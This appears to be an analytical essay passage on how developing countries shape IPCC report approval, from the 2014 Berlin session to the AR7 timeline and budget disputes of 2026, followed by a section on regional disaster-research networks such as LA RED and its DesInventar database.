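About 120 of the 195 governments attend a typical session and around 40 take an active part, according to Hughes and colleagues. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active, but most of the governments that stay silent or don't attend are also developing countries.

The official record of the Berlin meeting lists 260 delegates from 107 countries, an average of fewer than two and a half per country (IPCC, 2014). At least four contact groups met during the week, in addition to the full meeting and informal discussions. A delegation of one or two people has to choose which of these to attend.

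Delegations can save effort by working in coalitions, and Hughes and colleagues observed groupings much like those in the UN climate negotiations. A small country can let an ally speak and then add its support, but the ally chooses the subject. In Berlin, the Comoros asked that a sentence on bioenergy mention how much arable land is available. Brazil, a major producer of sugarcane ethanol, replied that the issue was productivity rather than land, and the sentence stayed as it was.

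Small delegations sometimes win changes to the text. Saint Lucia and Norway persuaded the meeting to restore the median estimates of future warming, which the authors had removed. Bolivia's persistent objections to passages that assumed a carbon price led the authors to add a footnote saying they were not endorsing any carbon-pricing policy. Counting speeches also leaves out influence through written comments, where Crippa and Bayer found that Saint Lucia did well in AR6.

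### What developing countries changed in Berlin

That second section dealt with ethics and the purpose of climate policy, and some developing countries wanted it to stress the right to development and the eradication of poverty. Some developed countries replied that the risks of climate change were the reason for acting. After three days, the contact group agreed on a paragraph presenting sustainable development and equity as a basis for assessing climate policies, with a warning that some efforts to cut emissions could undermine the fight against poverty.

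Many other disputes were about a few words:

| Subject | What some developing countries wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climate finance | More emphasis on the lack of an agreed definition (Peru, China, Venezuela) | The sentence now opens with the lack of a definition, and the estimates follow |
| Converting other gases into carbon dioxide equivalents | A statement that no single method compares all the consequences accurately (Brazil, Peru, China, Bolivia, Saint Lucia) | A milder statement that all methods have limitations and uncertainties |
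| Bioenergy | No mention of "risks", especially to food security (Brazil) | "Risks" went, "concerns" stayed |
| Ending fossil fuel subsidies | Deletion of a sentence on the emission cuts this could bring (Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt, Venezuela) | The sentence stayed, but no longer called the cuts "significant" or mentioned the net benefit to society |
| Emissions from building infrastructure | Return of an earlier sentence saying these were over five times higher per head in industrialised countries (China, Saudi Arabia) | The United States, Britain and the Netherlands objected, and the sentence stayed out |

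The change on climate finance was a fair correction. Rich countries had promised money to poor ones without agreeing on what would count toward the promise, and a reader who saw the dollar figures first could easily have taken them as settled. The changes on bioenergy and subsidies look more like exporters protecting an industry. The infrastructure sentence had been in the December draft, so the authors presumably thought the chapters supported it, but Northern governments kept it out.

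The Earth Negotiations Bulletin names the countries that speak in the full meeting, but when it reports on contact groups it usually refers only to "one developing country" or "some developed countries". Outsiders can therefore find out which countries changed the table above more easily than which changed the paragraph on equity, though the paragraph probably mattered more.

### The figures on income

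The worst dispute in Berlin was over how to group countries. The authors had sorted them into the World Bank's four income groups (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high) and used those groups in several emissions figures. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) reports that the disputed material showed industrialised countries had historically contributed most to emissions, but that their emissions had begun to level off in the previous decade while those of upper-middle-income countries grew rapidly.

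Governments were due to agree a new climate treaty in Paris the following year. The existing treaty divided them into industrialised countries, listed in its Annex I, and everyone else. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Bahamas were outside Annex I, but the World Bank classed them as high-income. A chart that grouped them with Germany and the United States might have helped anyone who wanted the three to take on similar obligations.

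The opponents also argued on scientific grounds that income was only one of many relevant variables, that it did not "capture history", and that sorting countries by their income in a single year would bias the results. The last point has some merit. Suppose two countries were equally poor in 1990, and one industrialised while the other stagnated. By 2010 the first is in the upper-middle group and the second is still in the low group. A chart that follows the 2010 upper-middle group back through time will show steep growth partly because countries that grew fast ended up in that group. This bias affects only trends, not comparisons of emissions in a single year.

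The authors replied that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed and that researchers used it widely. They said that using four income groups grouped similar countries together and separated different ones, while a split into developed and developing would hide the low-income countries, whose emissions were still small, by grouping them with China. Countries that supported the authors pointed out that nobody had a robust definition of "developed".

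A contact group spent three days on this. Some countries suggested a footnote saying that the groups had no meaning outside the report, but others rejected it as insufficient. On the last day, the authors offered to keep nearly the same four groups but drop the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on methods. Several countries rejected that too.

On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, the German co-chair, told the full meeting that there was no agreement and proposed deleting the figures. Three of the four deleted figures used income groups and the other used regions. The contact group failed to agree on replacement text, so two paragraphs and part of a third were also deleted. Several countries, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, then opposed even references to the chapters containing the deleted material, and the meeting removed two of them.

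One deleted figure compared the emissions produced within each income group's territory with those from making the goods that group consumed. Developing countries have often argued that factories in China emit carbon on behalf of shoppers in Europe, so the deletion also removed evidence that would have helped their case.

Thirteen delegations recorded reservations about the income groups: the Bahamas, Bolivia, Egypt, India, Iraq, Jordan, Malaysia, the Maldives, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela. None was a low-income country under the World Bank's classification at the time. Madagascar, which was classified as low-income, joined Saint Lucia, Mexico and several rich countries in expressing concern about the deletions.

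The written statements from the Bahamas, Jordan, Malaysia, the Maldives and Qatar are nearly identical to Saudi Arabia's, including the list of passages they objected to. *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, describes Saudi Arabia reading its statement and the others supporting it. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, and Saudi Arabia depends on oil, so their shared text is surprising. The Maldives may have shared the worry about being moved into a richer group, or may have lacked the staff to draft its own position.

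### Three readings by the authors

Within days, Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and a coordinating lead author of the report, asked on a blog whether the approval process was broken. He wrote that governments had treated text as unacceptable if it was "inconsistent with their interests and positions in multilateral negotiations". In July 2014, *Science* published three articles by others who had worked on the report.

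In *Getting serious about categorizing countries*, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi objected that a few governments could block findings that many scientists had spent years checking. They thought the missing material was important because no agreement could stabilise the climate without the emerging economies. They did not think the IPCC could avoid such disputes by choosing safer subjects, because its conclusions on emissions always bear on policy.

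Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, called the complaint about government overreach misleadingly simple. Choosing how to group countries has political consequences even when none are intended, so in their view a government that objected to the groups was not necessarily interfering with the science. They wanted to keep government approval because it gives governments some ownership of the summary and sets it apart from other technical reports. According to National Geographic (2014), they proposed that scientists and policymakers talk more, and earlier, while the report was being developed.

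Edenhofer and Jan Minx, who headed the group's technical support unit, compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. They thought scientists should chart the routes to different climate goals and governments should choose among them. In *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement from PIK, the Potsdam institute where Edenhofer worked, he was asked whether the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. He said that it had not, and that it was still consistent with the chapters. He thought the real difficulty was that facts and values are entangled in this kind of research, and that new procedures alone would not solve it.

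The map metaphor doesn't quite settle the Berlin dispute, because mapmakers also decide what to draw. No measurement could show whether Saudi Arabia belongs with Germany or with India. Dubash and colleagues are right about that, but that doesn't make deletion a good outcome. The authors could have grouped the same data in two or three ways to show readers how much the choice mattered. They might have had time to prepare this if the argument had begun a year earlier.

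Despite their criticisms, Edenhofer and Stavins joined colleagues in discussing the difficulties IPCC authors face while still considering the IPCC the most visible channel between scholars and policymakers (Chan, Carraro et al., 2016).

### Agreement on the whole document

Six months after Berlin, governments met in Copenhagen to approve the summary of the AR5 synthesis report. About 450 people attended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014). *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (De Pryck, 2021) uses ethnographic methods to study how the summary came about.

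De Pryck found that participants reached consensus on the document as a whole, not on individual statements, because authors and governments could each find their own perspectives somewhere in it. A government might tolerate a sentence on deep emission cuts, for example, because another paragraph mentions equity. Many of the compromises dated from earlier stages, and participants added new ones to them.

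This suggests that the best measure of a country's influence is whether, and how prominently, its concerns appear in the summary, rather than how many of its amendments succeed. But De Pryck also found that the mixture of scientific and diplomatic language tends to present climate change as a problem without context or politics. The Berlin text on historical responsibility fits this description. Developing countries got the subject into the summary, but the text states that countries' past and future contributions to greenhouse gases in the atmosphere are different without naming any country, so it can't be used against one.

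### Delegates who leave before the end

Governments approved the three Working Group summaries for AR6 online because of the pandemic, and met in person for the synthesis report in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* summary, based on Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reporting, argued that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had succeeded in weakening the message, though a delegation might describe the same edit as a correction. The list includes the world's largest economy and two developing countries, which suggests that a country's emissions or fossil fuel sales can matter more than whether it belongs to the global North or South.

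The Interlaken meeting was due to end on Friday but ran until Sunday evening. By Saturday night, many delegates, including many from developing countries, had left because they could not change their travel plans, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). One delegate, close to tears, protested that "the ones struggling the most are the ones that are leaving". Third World Network reported that few people attended the final approval, and only a handful of them were delegates from developing countries.

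Consensus protects a country only while its delegates are present to object. The hardest paragraphs, where an objection would matter most, come last. By then, a delegate travelling on the Trust Fund's money may have had to leave, and a ministry that sent one person has nobody to take over. Larger delegations can work in shifts and stay until the end.

The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, tried to prevent a repeat at the February 2025 meeting in Hangzhou, China. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025), he opened by asking governments not to overrun, because of the effect on the least developed countries. The meeting still overran by more than 30 hours, and many of the smallest delegations, mostly from small islands and the least developed countries, missed the final decisions.

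Skea told Keating, McSweeney and Tandon (2025, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*) that the five-day meeting had six days' work on its agenda. Governments were approving chapter outlines and arguing over AR7's dates, not approving a summary, but Skea said the discussion of the outlines was somewhat like an approval session. Jamaica spoke for the island states that had already left. Australia observed that many of the absent countries were "precisely those who lack capacity and depend on IPCC's assessments".

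Having a spokesperson helps, but Jamaica could only defend positions the islands had agreed on before their delegates left. If somebody proposed new wording at midnight on Saturday, Jamaica had to guess what Tuvalu would think. Nobody seems to have compared the text governments settled before and after a scheduled close, so the effect on content is unknown. A researcher could attempt the comparison, since Earth Negotiations Bulletin names many of the speakers and often gives the day.

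### A corrective or a veto

The approval process gives governments more power to remove text than to add it. A new sentence needs support in the chapters, the authors' agreement and the consent of every government, but a few governments can get a sentence removed by continuing to object. Developing countries can therefore block a framing they dislike far more easily than they can replace it with their own. They also cannot make up for missing research during the session. If the literature contains little on African farmers, for example, delegates cannot fill that gap in the summary, because the chapters it must draw on are already written.

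The same imbalance lets small groups of developing countries block proposals that larger groups support. In Hangzhou, the co-chairs of Working Group I proposed adding plain-language overviews to the chapters, in response to complaints that local officials and the public could not follow the jargon. About 20 countries, including Chile, China and Libya, supported the proposal, but Algeria, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia did not. India argued that the overviews would compete with the Summary for Policymakers and would also need line-by-line approval. Delegates dropped the overviews and asked authors to write clear executive summaries instead.

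Using a dataset of exchanges between governments and scientists in the IPCC, Hai (2021), in *Scientific Consensus and International Climate Cooperation*, found that governments influence the text most where the science is uncertain. This is somewhat reassuring about well-established physical findings, but less so about responsibility for emissions, because the data behind the deleted figures were fairly good and the dispute was over how to categorize them.

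Supporters of approval argue that it gives governments ownership of the result. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the contents because they had approved the report. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter on the practice, argues that governments can make the reports less relevant to policy while taking ownership of them.

In Berlin, approval seems to have secured governments' assent, but only after material they would otherwise have rejected was removed. The countries that objected to income groups joined in approving the summary once the figures were gone. They directed their objections at the chapters and the Technical Summary, which they had not negotiated, and several declared that they would not consider themselves bound by the groupings there.

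Some of the IPCC specialists whom Hughes and colleagues consulted thought a new panel could skip this last step. Governments would approve the outline and comment on drafts, but the authors would have the final word, much as they do in international AI reports. This would end the veto, but it would also remove the stage at which developing countries won the paragraph on equity and the caveat on climate finance. They would have to rely on written comments, which take staff time that many ministries don't have. De Pryck (2023), in *Why the IPCC Can't Escape Climate Politics*, argues that the IPCC should accept its political role instead of trying to confine itself to technical work.

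On the evidence from Berlin, line-by-line approval does correct Northern framing, but mainly for countries that can send several experienced delegates and keep them there. Brazil and India can use the process whenever they like, while countries such as the Comoros can use it only if they attend, the relevant paragraph comes up while they are in the room, and no larger ally disagrees. The IPCC could help smaller delegations by refusing to settle contested text after the scheduled close, but any government could then block a decision by prolonging the debate until that time.

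## Whether wider participation slows an assessment

Since January 2024, governments have failed at six in-person meetings in a row to agree when to publish AR7's three Working Group reports. India, Saudi Arabia, China, Kenya and others want a longer schedule, arguing that a short one excludes authors and reviewers from developing countries. Most small island states and many of the least developed countries want the reports sooner and say delay would hurt them most. According to Climate Analytics' *IPCC input into the second Global Stocktake still on the table* (2025), governments usually adopt the dates the co-chairs propose without negotiating them.

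### The 2028 global stocktake

Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress on climate change every five years. This review, the global stocktake, is meant to guide national emissions targets and decisions on climate finance. The first ended in Dubai in 2023. Governments drew heavily on AR6 and called for a transition away from fossil fuels and a tripling of renewable energy. The second is due to end in November 2028 at COP33, that year's UN climate summit.

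The co-chairs first proposed that governments approve the three reports between May and August 2028. By October 2026 there were four options. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, sets them out. The numbers in brackets are months since the IPCC announced the authors in August 2025.

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
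|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the co-chairs' revised proposal) | May 2028 (33) | July 2028 (35) | September 2028 (37) |
| 2 | May 2028 (33) | September 2028 (37) | February 2029 (42) |
| 3 (based on Saudi and Indian submissions) | May 2028 (33) | April 2029 (44) | July 2029 (47) |
| 4 | April 2028 (32) | July 2028 (35) | October 2028 (38) |

Every option schedules the physical science report for May 2028 or earlier. The argument is over the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions, and the longest schedule would add nine or ten months to each.

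Even the 2028 dates are late for the stocktake. Its technical phase, when experts review the evidence, will probably end in June 2028, and only the physical science report would be out by then. Governments can still consider "critical information" that arrives later, as long as it is well before the summit. Under option 1, they would get the report on cutting emissions about two months before COP33, whereas they had AR6's equivalent more than a year and a half before the Dubai summit.

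India argues that the stocktake is not the IPCC's business and that no IPCC rule requires its reports to meet the deadline. The IPCC's assessment cycle and the stocktake's schedule don't line up in any case. From 2017, governments considered a five-year IPCC cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway, and a seven-year cycle with special reports for each stocktake. The task group they set up could not agree on any of these.

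### The case for more time

In Lima in October 2025, Kenya called a realistic timeline "a great equalizer", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025). Kenya was mainly concerned about the work that falls on focal points. Governments comment on the second draft of each report and again on the final one. A focal point with two staff has to find national experts, collect their comments and get several ministries to agree on them. The same people may also represent the country at the UN climate talks. If the next draft arrives as soon as they finish reviewing the last, they may have to skip it.

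*Clash over IPCC's AR7 timeline* (Bomzan, 2025) describes how India turned this complaint into specific requests. India wanted eight weeks for each review, none of them in June or from October to December, when UN climate meetings take place or governments are preparing for them. It also wanted a month between each review and the next authors' meeting, and no back-to-back approval sessions. Saudi Arabia, Kenya, South Africa and China supported these proposals.

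Saudi Arabia added that a short cycle would leave out research from developing countries, where publishing takes longer and access to journals is worse. The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026) reports the same argument for a 2029 release. But India suggested in Lima that the IPCC could keep its existing cut-off date for literature and extend only the stages after it. Authors would then have more time to find and read studies published before the cut-off, and reviewers would have more time to point out omissions, but later research would still be excluded.

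The schedule is also tighter for authors than its supporters suggest. Antigua and Barbuda said that a cycle of about six and a half years was consistent with AR5 and AR6, but much of a cycle passes before anyone starts writing. The IPCC selected AR6's authors in early 2018. They had about three and a half years until governments approved the Working Group I report, and about four years for the other two. AR7's authors would have about three years under option 1. The pandemic accounts for some of AR6's extra time, but the Saudi and Indian dates would give Working Groups II and III about as much time as they had in AR6.

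### The reply from small and poor countries

In Lima, two of the three co-chairs from developing countries spoke against a long extension. Joy Pereira of Malaysia said that intervals could be too short for a thorough assessment, but that a longer timeline risked losing authors' commitment and could undermine inclusivity. Winston Chow of Singapore, speaking for all the co-chairs, said that extending the timeline would harm inclusivity. In earlier cycles, the authors with the least support were the most likely to drop out. Sweden pointed out that a later date would also give authors more literature to read.

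Climate Analytics, which advises small island states in climate negotiations, argues that developing countries participate more fully when there is a specific effort to include them. One proposal put to the Lima meeting was to pay for two delegates from each eligible developing country at IPCC sessions instead of one. The second delegate could cover a contact group while the first stayed in the main meeting. Governments postponed the decision.

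Late reports do more harm to countries that can't replace them. India and China have climate institutes that could brief their negotiators before COP33 without AR7. Australia told the Lima meeting that IPCC reports allow countries with little climate science of their own to take part in international meetings. The Gambia said delay would weaken climate ambition and finance for developing countries.

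The smallest governments have the fewest people to review drafts, but most of those that spoke did not ask for more time. The Bahamas mentioned its small scientific community but still supported the original schedule. This counts against the claim that short reviews are the main obstacle for countries with little capacity. These governments may expect to send few comments whatever the schedule, and so care more about having the finished report.

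### From Lima to Addis Ababa

In Lima the co-chairs offered a compromise that lengthened some reviews and left two months between approval sessions, but kept all three reports in 2028. Chile, Colombia, Malaysia, Nepal, Palau and many others accepted it. Kenya said it still meant years of back-to-back work, and India and Saudi Arabia continued to insist on 2029. Governments approved a budget for 2026 so that authors could keep working, and put off the rest.

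Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, left the dates off the provisional agenda for the next meeting, in Bangkok in March 2026, because he had seen no sign that governments were ready to change their positions. Saudi Arabia, India, China, Kenya and others insisted on adding them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that some countries with limited resources had stayed away because the dates were not on the agenda. Antigua and Barbuda said that many absent island states would have wanted to speak. The countries asking for a more inclusive schedule had therefore opened the debate while many of the governments that disagreed with them were absent.

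Skea had warned that the IPCC could publish everything by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on the dates by the end of 2026. The October meeting in Addis Ababa was their last chance to agree in person. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting describes a week of bitter disagreement. The group negotiating the dates worked past its allotted time only on the second-to-last day, when it produced seven options and cut them to four.

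The meeting overran on the Friday evening, and many delegations from island states and the least developed countries had to leave. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, reports that the IPCC then suspended the session. The suspension avoided a repeat of Hangzhou, where governments made the final decisions without such delegations, but it also suited anyone who wanted a later date. Tina Stege, the Marshall Islands' climate envoy, called the week "a shameful play for time when there is no time to waste".

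### The budget

By then the dispute had extended to the budget, with some governments objecting to proposals because the planned meetings implied particular publication dates. Saudi Arabia had done this in Lima, where it opposed even taking note of the forecast budgets for 2027 and 2028. Governments settled that argument with a footnote, but in Addis Ababa they could not agree on a budget for 2027.

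The IPCC's Trust Fund was already shrinking, and without a budget the secretariat may not spend even the money it has. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and AR7 contributing author, warned that the IPCC would have had to severely curtail its author meetings and panel sessions. In November, scientists working on the reports published an open letter about the funding and the dates, according to *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026).

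A dispute over how to include authors from developing countries therefore came within weeks of stopping the payments that many of them rely on to travel to meetings. European authors could have asked their own governments to pay.

Governments resumed the session online on 1 December and reached agreement early on 4 December. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the online session describes the result as a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". Governments again put off deciding the dates, until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that work could continue on all its planned reports. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told a French newspaper that the announcement was "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief also heard that the decision covered work only up to the Singapore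 meeting and left other AR7 milestones open.

If Skea's deadline was right, governments can no longer have all three reports in 2028.

### African countries and the online session

Before the December session, more than 30 African countries wrote to the secretariat about the difficulty of taking part online. They cited unreliable electricity and internet connections, time differences and a lack of suitable places to join from. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries could participate because of these constraints. If so, more than four fifths of Africa's 54 countries were absent when governments agreed on the budget by consensus.

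The number comes from one negotiator, and readers could check it against the IPCC's list of participants. But African authors described the same problems during the pandemic.

Online meetings had been in dispute since at least March. At the Bangkok session, Japan and the Gambia wanted the IPCC to consider rules for virtual and hybrid sessions. Saudi Arabia replied that connections could fail, and that in a hybrid meeting delegates from rich countries would attend in person while those from poor countries watched on a screen. The December session supports the first objection. But waiting for the next in-person meeting would have left the IPCC without a budget in January, which could have kept African authors from attending their own meetings. The secretariat could reduce the problem by paying for delegates to join from UN offices or hotels with reliable power and internet, which would cost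 much less than flying them to Geneva.

### Whether inclusion costs time

AR7 has a record share of authors from developing countries, and in October 2025 Vautard said that its teams were keeping to the co-chairs' schedule, so appointing these authors had not delayed the drafting. Most of the measures that help them, such as paid assistants and journal access, apply during drafting and don't require a later publication date.

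Judging by the Saudi and Indian schedule, longer government reviews would delay the two reports in dispute by nine or ten months. That is modest in a cycle of six and a half years, but it would be far too long for the international reports on AI, which come out more often. Nobody seems to have checked what the extra months would achieve. The IPCC publishes governments' comments on its drafts, so a researcher could test whether longer reviews in past cycles brought in more comments from developing countries, and whether authors accepted them.

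The uncertainty can also discourage scientists from taking part. After the Hangzhou meeting, a scientist told Keating and colleagues that it would be hard to accept a nomination without knowing when the IPCC would need so much of their time. Accepting is likely to be harder still for scientists whose universities have no one else to teach their courses.

### Whether inclusion is an excuse

Some participants think the argument about inclusion is a pretext for delay. A developed-country official quoted by The Jakarta Post said that some of the arguments were "quite obviously quibbling". In a report on the Hangzhou meeting carried by changemakr.asia, sources said that China and some other richer developing countries seemed keen to keep the findings out of the stocktake, fearing pressure to cut their emissions.

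Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Russia, which has plenty of scientists and officials, called the Saudi and Indian schedule "ideal". Saudi Arabia has oil exports to protect. The objectors also had less need to compromise, because every meeting that ended without agreement made the 2028 dates harder to meet.

Kenya's position is harder to explain this way. Kenya has no comparable oil industry, and it told the Lima meeting that it suffers from extreme weather while bearing less responsibility for climate change. India's requests were also detailed enough for the co-chairs to meet some of them. Kenya may be sincere in making the argument even if Saudi Arabia makes it because it is convenient. One way to tell the difference would be to offer focal points money for extra staff during reviews. A government mainly worried about capacity should then become more flexible about the dates.

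South Africa complained in Lima that some delegations, which it did not name, were intimidating developing countries to make them change their positions. If that is true, some governments may not have said what they really wanted.

### Divisions among developing countries

Developing countries disagreed about the co-chairs' schedule in Lima, so treating them as a single group hides most of the dispute. Among African countries, Kenya, South Africa, Ghana, Burundi and Zimbabwe objected to the schedule, while the Gambia and São Tomé and Príncipe supported it. Among South American countries, Venezuela objected, while Chile, Peru and Colombia were in favour. The least developed countries were also split, with Burundi against the schedule and the Gambia for it.

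Burundi wanted more time for national consultations and data collection, while Vanuatu feared going into important international meetings without the latest science. A rule that gave developing countries as a group more say over the schedule would not settle whose concern should come first.

The split is hard to see because the IPCC's minutes don't show which government made each statement. France and Germany want the speakers named. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia opposed even counting the speakers on each side and suggested identifying them only as from a developed or a developing country, which would make Kenya's statements indistinguishable from Vanuatu's.

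## Regional disaster-research networks in Latin America, Africa and Asia

Disaster researchers in Latin America, South Asia and Africa have built their own networks instead of waiting for places on a global report. Their members do not need to be nominated by a focal point, and they can publish without government approval. They can also choose their own research questions, train their own students and publish in their own languages. However, much of their funding has come from donors in rich countries.

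LA RED began in Latin America in 1992, Duryog Nivaran in South Asia in the mid-1990s, and Periperi U, a partnership of African universities, in 2006. Most of the available information about the first two comes from the networks themselves or from organisations that work with them. Periperi U has also had an outside evaluation.

### LA RED

Sixteen people founded LA RED, the Network for Social Studies on Disaster Prevention in Latin America, in Puerto Limón, Costa Rica. According to LA RED, natural scientists and engineers dominated disaster research at the time and concentrated on the consequences of major disasters. The founders were more interested in what made people vulnerable. In their research agenda, they treated disasters as an "unsolved problem of the development process". For example, if a school collapses in an earthquake because the builder used too little steel, the cause lies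 in how a society builds and inspects its schools, even though the earthquake itself is natural.

The idea originated outside Latin America. Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner, three researchers in Britain, had made a similar argument in *Nature* in 1976. LA RED developed it for the region and drew practical distinctions from it. In 1996, for example, two of its researchers distinguished corrective risk management, such as strengthening an existing school, from prospective risk management, such as building the next school away from a flood plain. They added compensatory risk management, such as insurance, for the risk that remains.

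Foreign donors supported the early research. LA RED's *Estado, sociedad y gestión de los desastres en América Latina* (1996) compares how eight countries, from Mexico to Peru, organised disaster prevention and response. The British government's aid agency, the European Union's humanitarian office and a Canadian public research funder paid for the project. LA RED built on an earlier study in Central America, also supported by the Canadian funder, that had brought together some of the region's social scientists.

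By 2014, LA RED had published 20 books and nine issues of a journal. English-speaking researchers seem to have made little use of this work. The 2003 second edition of *At Risk*, a standard textbook on vulnerability to disasters with Wisner as lead author, lists more than 1,400 works in its bibliography. Only 14 were by Latin American authors and three were in Spanish, although researchers in the region had written hundreds of texts over the previous decade. Wisner and his co-authors knew about LA RED and praised its contribution, so the omission probably had more to do with language than with ignorance of the network.

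The IPCC made more use of LA RED. Its archive for the 2012 special report on extreme events includes a copy of the 1996 comparison, so at least some of the network's work in Spanish reached the report's authors. Two of LA RED's leading researchers, Allan Lavell of Costa Rica and Omar Darío Cardona of Colombia, were coordinating lead authors of the report's first two chapters. Both had worked on disaster risk for some twenty years, so the IPCC might have appointed them anyway, but they had done much of that work through LA RED and had already helped to define the report's subject.

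LA RED has outlasted its early grants. In 2014 it had a core group of 31 researchers, and UNDRR describes it as a focal point for hundreds of people and institutions. *Time in a bottle*, a review of the region's disaster studies, calls it the most influential group in the field. LA RED describes its structure as "virtual", and its members have worked as consultants to UN agencies and development banks, individually and in teams. Such a network is presumably cheap to run, because most members earn their living elsewhere.

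### How DesInventar records small disasters

LA RED set up DesInventar, a database of disaster losses, in 1994. A research centre in Belgium runs EM-DAT, the best-known global database, which includes a disaster only if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads to a declared state of emergency or a call for international help.

*EM-DAT and quantitative analysis*, published on Radix, a website for disaster researchers, calls EM-DAT's two numerical thresholds for including a disaster arbitrary. It gives the example of a village of 90 people where lightning kills nine. The village has no power to declare an emergency and relies on help from nearby. EM-DAT would leave this disaster out, though it killed a tenth of the population.

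DesInventar has no minimum size, and it also divides disasters up differently:

| | EM-DAT | DesInventar |
|---|---|---|
| What one record covers | A whole event, such as a hurricane | The losses in one municipality or similar area |
| Smallest disaster included | One that meets any of the four conditions | Any that causes a loss |
| Lightning that kills nine villagers | No record | One record |
| A hurricane that damages 30 municipalities | One record | About 30 records |

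Each DesInventar record gives the place, date and type of event, and its effects. *Risk Information*, from APDIM, a UN centre for disaster data in Asia, lists effects including people killed, injured or evacuated; houses damaged or destroyed; hectares of crops, livestock, schools, hospitals and metres of road affected; and financial loss.

Because DesInventar's records are local, researchers can add them up by place and year. Suppose that 40 towns each lose two people and ten houses to landslides in one year. With five people to a house, about 50 people in each town would be homeless, so none of the landslides would reach either of EM-DAT's numerical thresholds. Unless somebody declared an emergency or asked for foreign help, EM-DAT would list none of them, while DesInventar would show 80 deaths and 400 destroyed houses. DesInventar would also show whether the same towns had landslides every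 year. If they did, that would suggest people were building in unsafe places.

The difference can be large even for a single type of hazard. At one point EM-DAT listed one landslide disaster in Nicaragua, while DesInventar listed 47. But comparing counts exaggerates the gap, because one storm can set off landslides in several municipalities and DesInventar counts each one separately.

Losses are a fairer comparison. PreventionWeb, a UNDRR website, estimates that small, recurrent disasters cause 14 per cent of disaster deaths but at least 42 per cent of economic losses in low- and middle-income countries. A finance ministry that relied on a list of large disasters would therefore miss at least two fifths of these losses.

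The figure for economic losses is probably the less reliable of the two, because UN analysts combining the databases have had to model the cost of small disasters from damage to houses, farms and local infrastructure. Compilers of local records also often rely on newspapers and civil defence reports, which are more likely to cover a flood in a provincial capital than a landslide in a remote valley. According to PreventionWeb, losses from small disasters are rising, but better reporting could explain some of the increase.

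A short record also makes small disasters seem to cause a larger share of losses than they do in the long run, because thirty years of data will probably miss an earthquake that happens about once every 300 years. For the same reason, DesInventar is of little use for estimating the risk of the very rare catastrophes that existential-risk researchers study.

### What the UN took from LA RED

DesInventar gave LA RED evidence for Lavell's 1994 claim that small and medium-sized disasters matter. In 2006, Cardona and Mabel Marulanda distinguished between intensive and extensive risk. Intensive risk is the risk of rare, severe disasters, usually where many people live close to a major hazard, as in a city on a fault line. Extensive risk is the risk of frequent, smaller losses spread over a wide area, mostly from floods, landslides, storms and fires.

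Which officials have to deal with disasters depends on whether extensive risk is counted. Preparing for a great earthquake requires seismologists, building codes and rescue teams. Repeated small floods often come from blocked drains, cleared hillsides and houses on cheap land beside a river, which are matters for town planners and local councils. LA RED used the term "socio-natural hazards" for floods and landslides that people help cause in this way.

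The UN adopted both the terminology and the database. PreventionWeb has a page explaining extensive risk to officials, and the newer version of the page cites a study of Colombia that used DesInventar and found that small events had a higher economic cost than large ones. UNDRR offers governments DesInventar Sendai, a version of the database for recording their losses. In September 2019, staff from a Periperi U university in Mozambique spent three days learning to use it.

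LA RED's members took some of these ideas to the UN themselves. Andrew Maskrey, who edited LA RED's 1993 book arguing that disasters are not natural, later coordinated UNDRR's *Global Assessment Report*. His position makes it harder to separate the network's achievements from his own.

Still, DesInventar is better evidence of influence than an author count, because researchers in developing countries chose what to measure and the UN adopted their method. Finding out whether governments then spent more on prevention, such as drains, and less on rescue would require comparing their budgets before and after they began using the database.

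### Duryog Nivaran

South Asian researchers and development workers had much the same complaint about disaster policy as LA RED's founders. Duryog Nivaran's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) traces the network to a group that came together in 1994, with members from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Nepal and a disaster training centre in Thailand. The Bangladeshi team belonged to what is now Practical Action, a British development charity. The network gives 1995 as its founding date and says it wanted to help organisations in the region share experience across borders.

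The network published research on women in disasters in 1997 and on vulnerability in 1998. Members at a 1997 workshop developed an approach to community-based disaster management, in which residents help to identify risks and plan for them, and the centre in Thailand refined and taught it. The members later decided this approach had limits and developed another that gave local government a larger role. A 2003 guide to gender in disaster management came out in four South Asian languages. The network's main publication, the *South Asia Disaster Report*, appeared six times between 2005 and 2016, and in 2025 the network was planning another edition for 2026.

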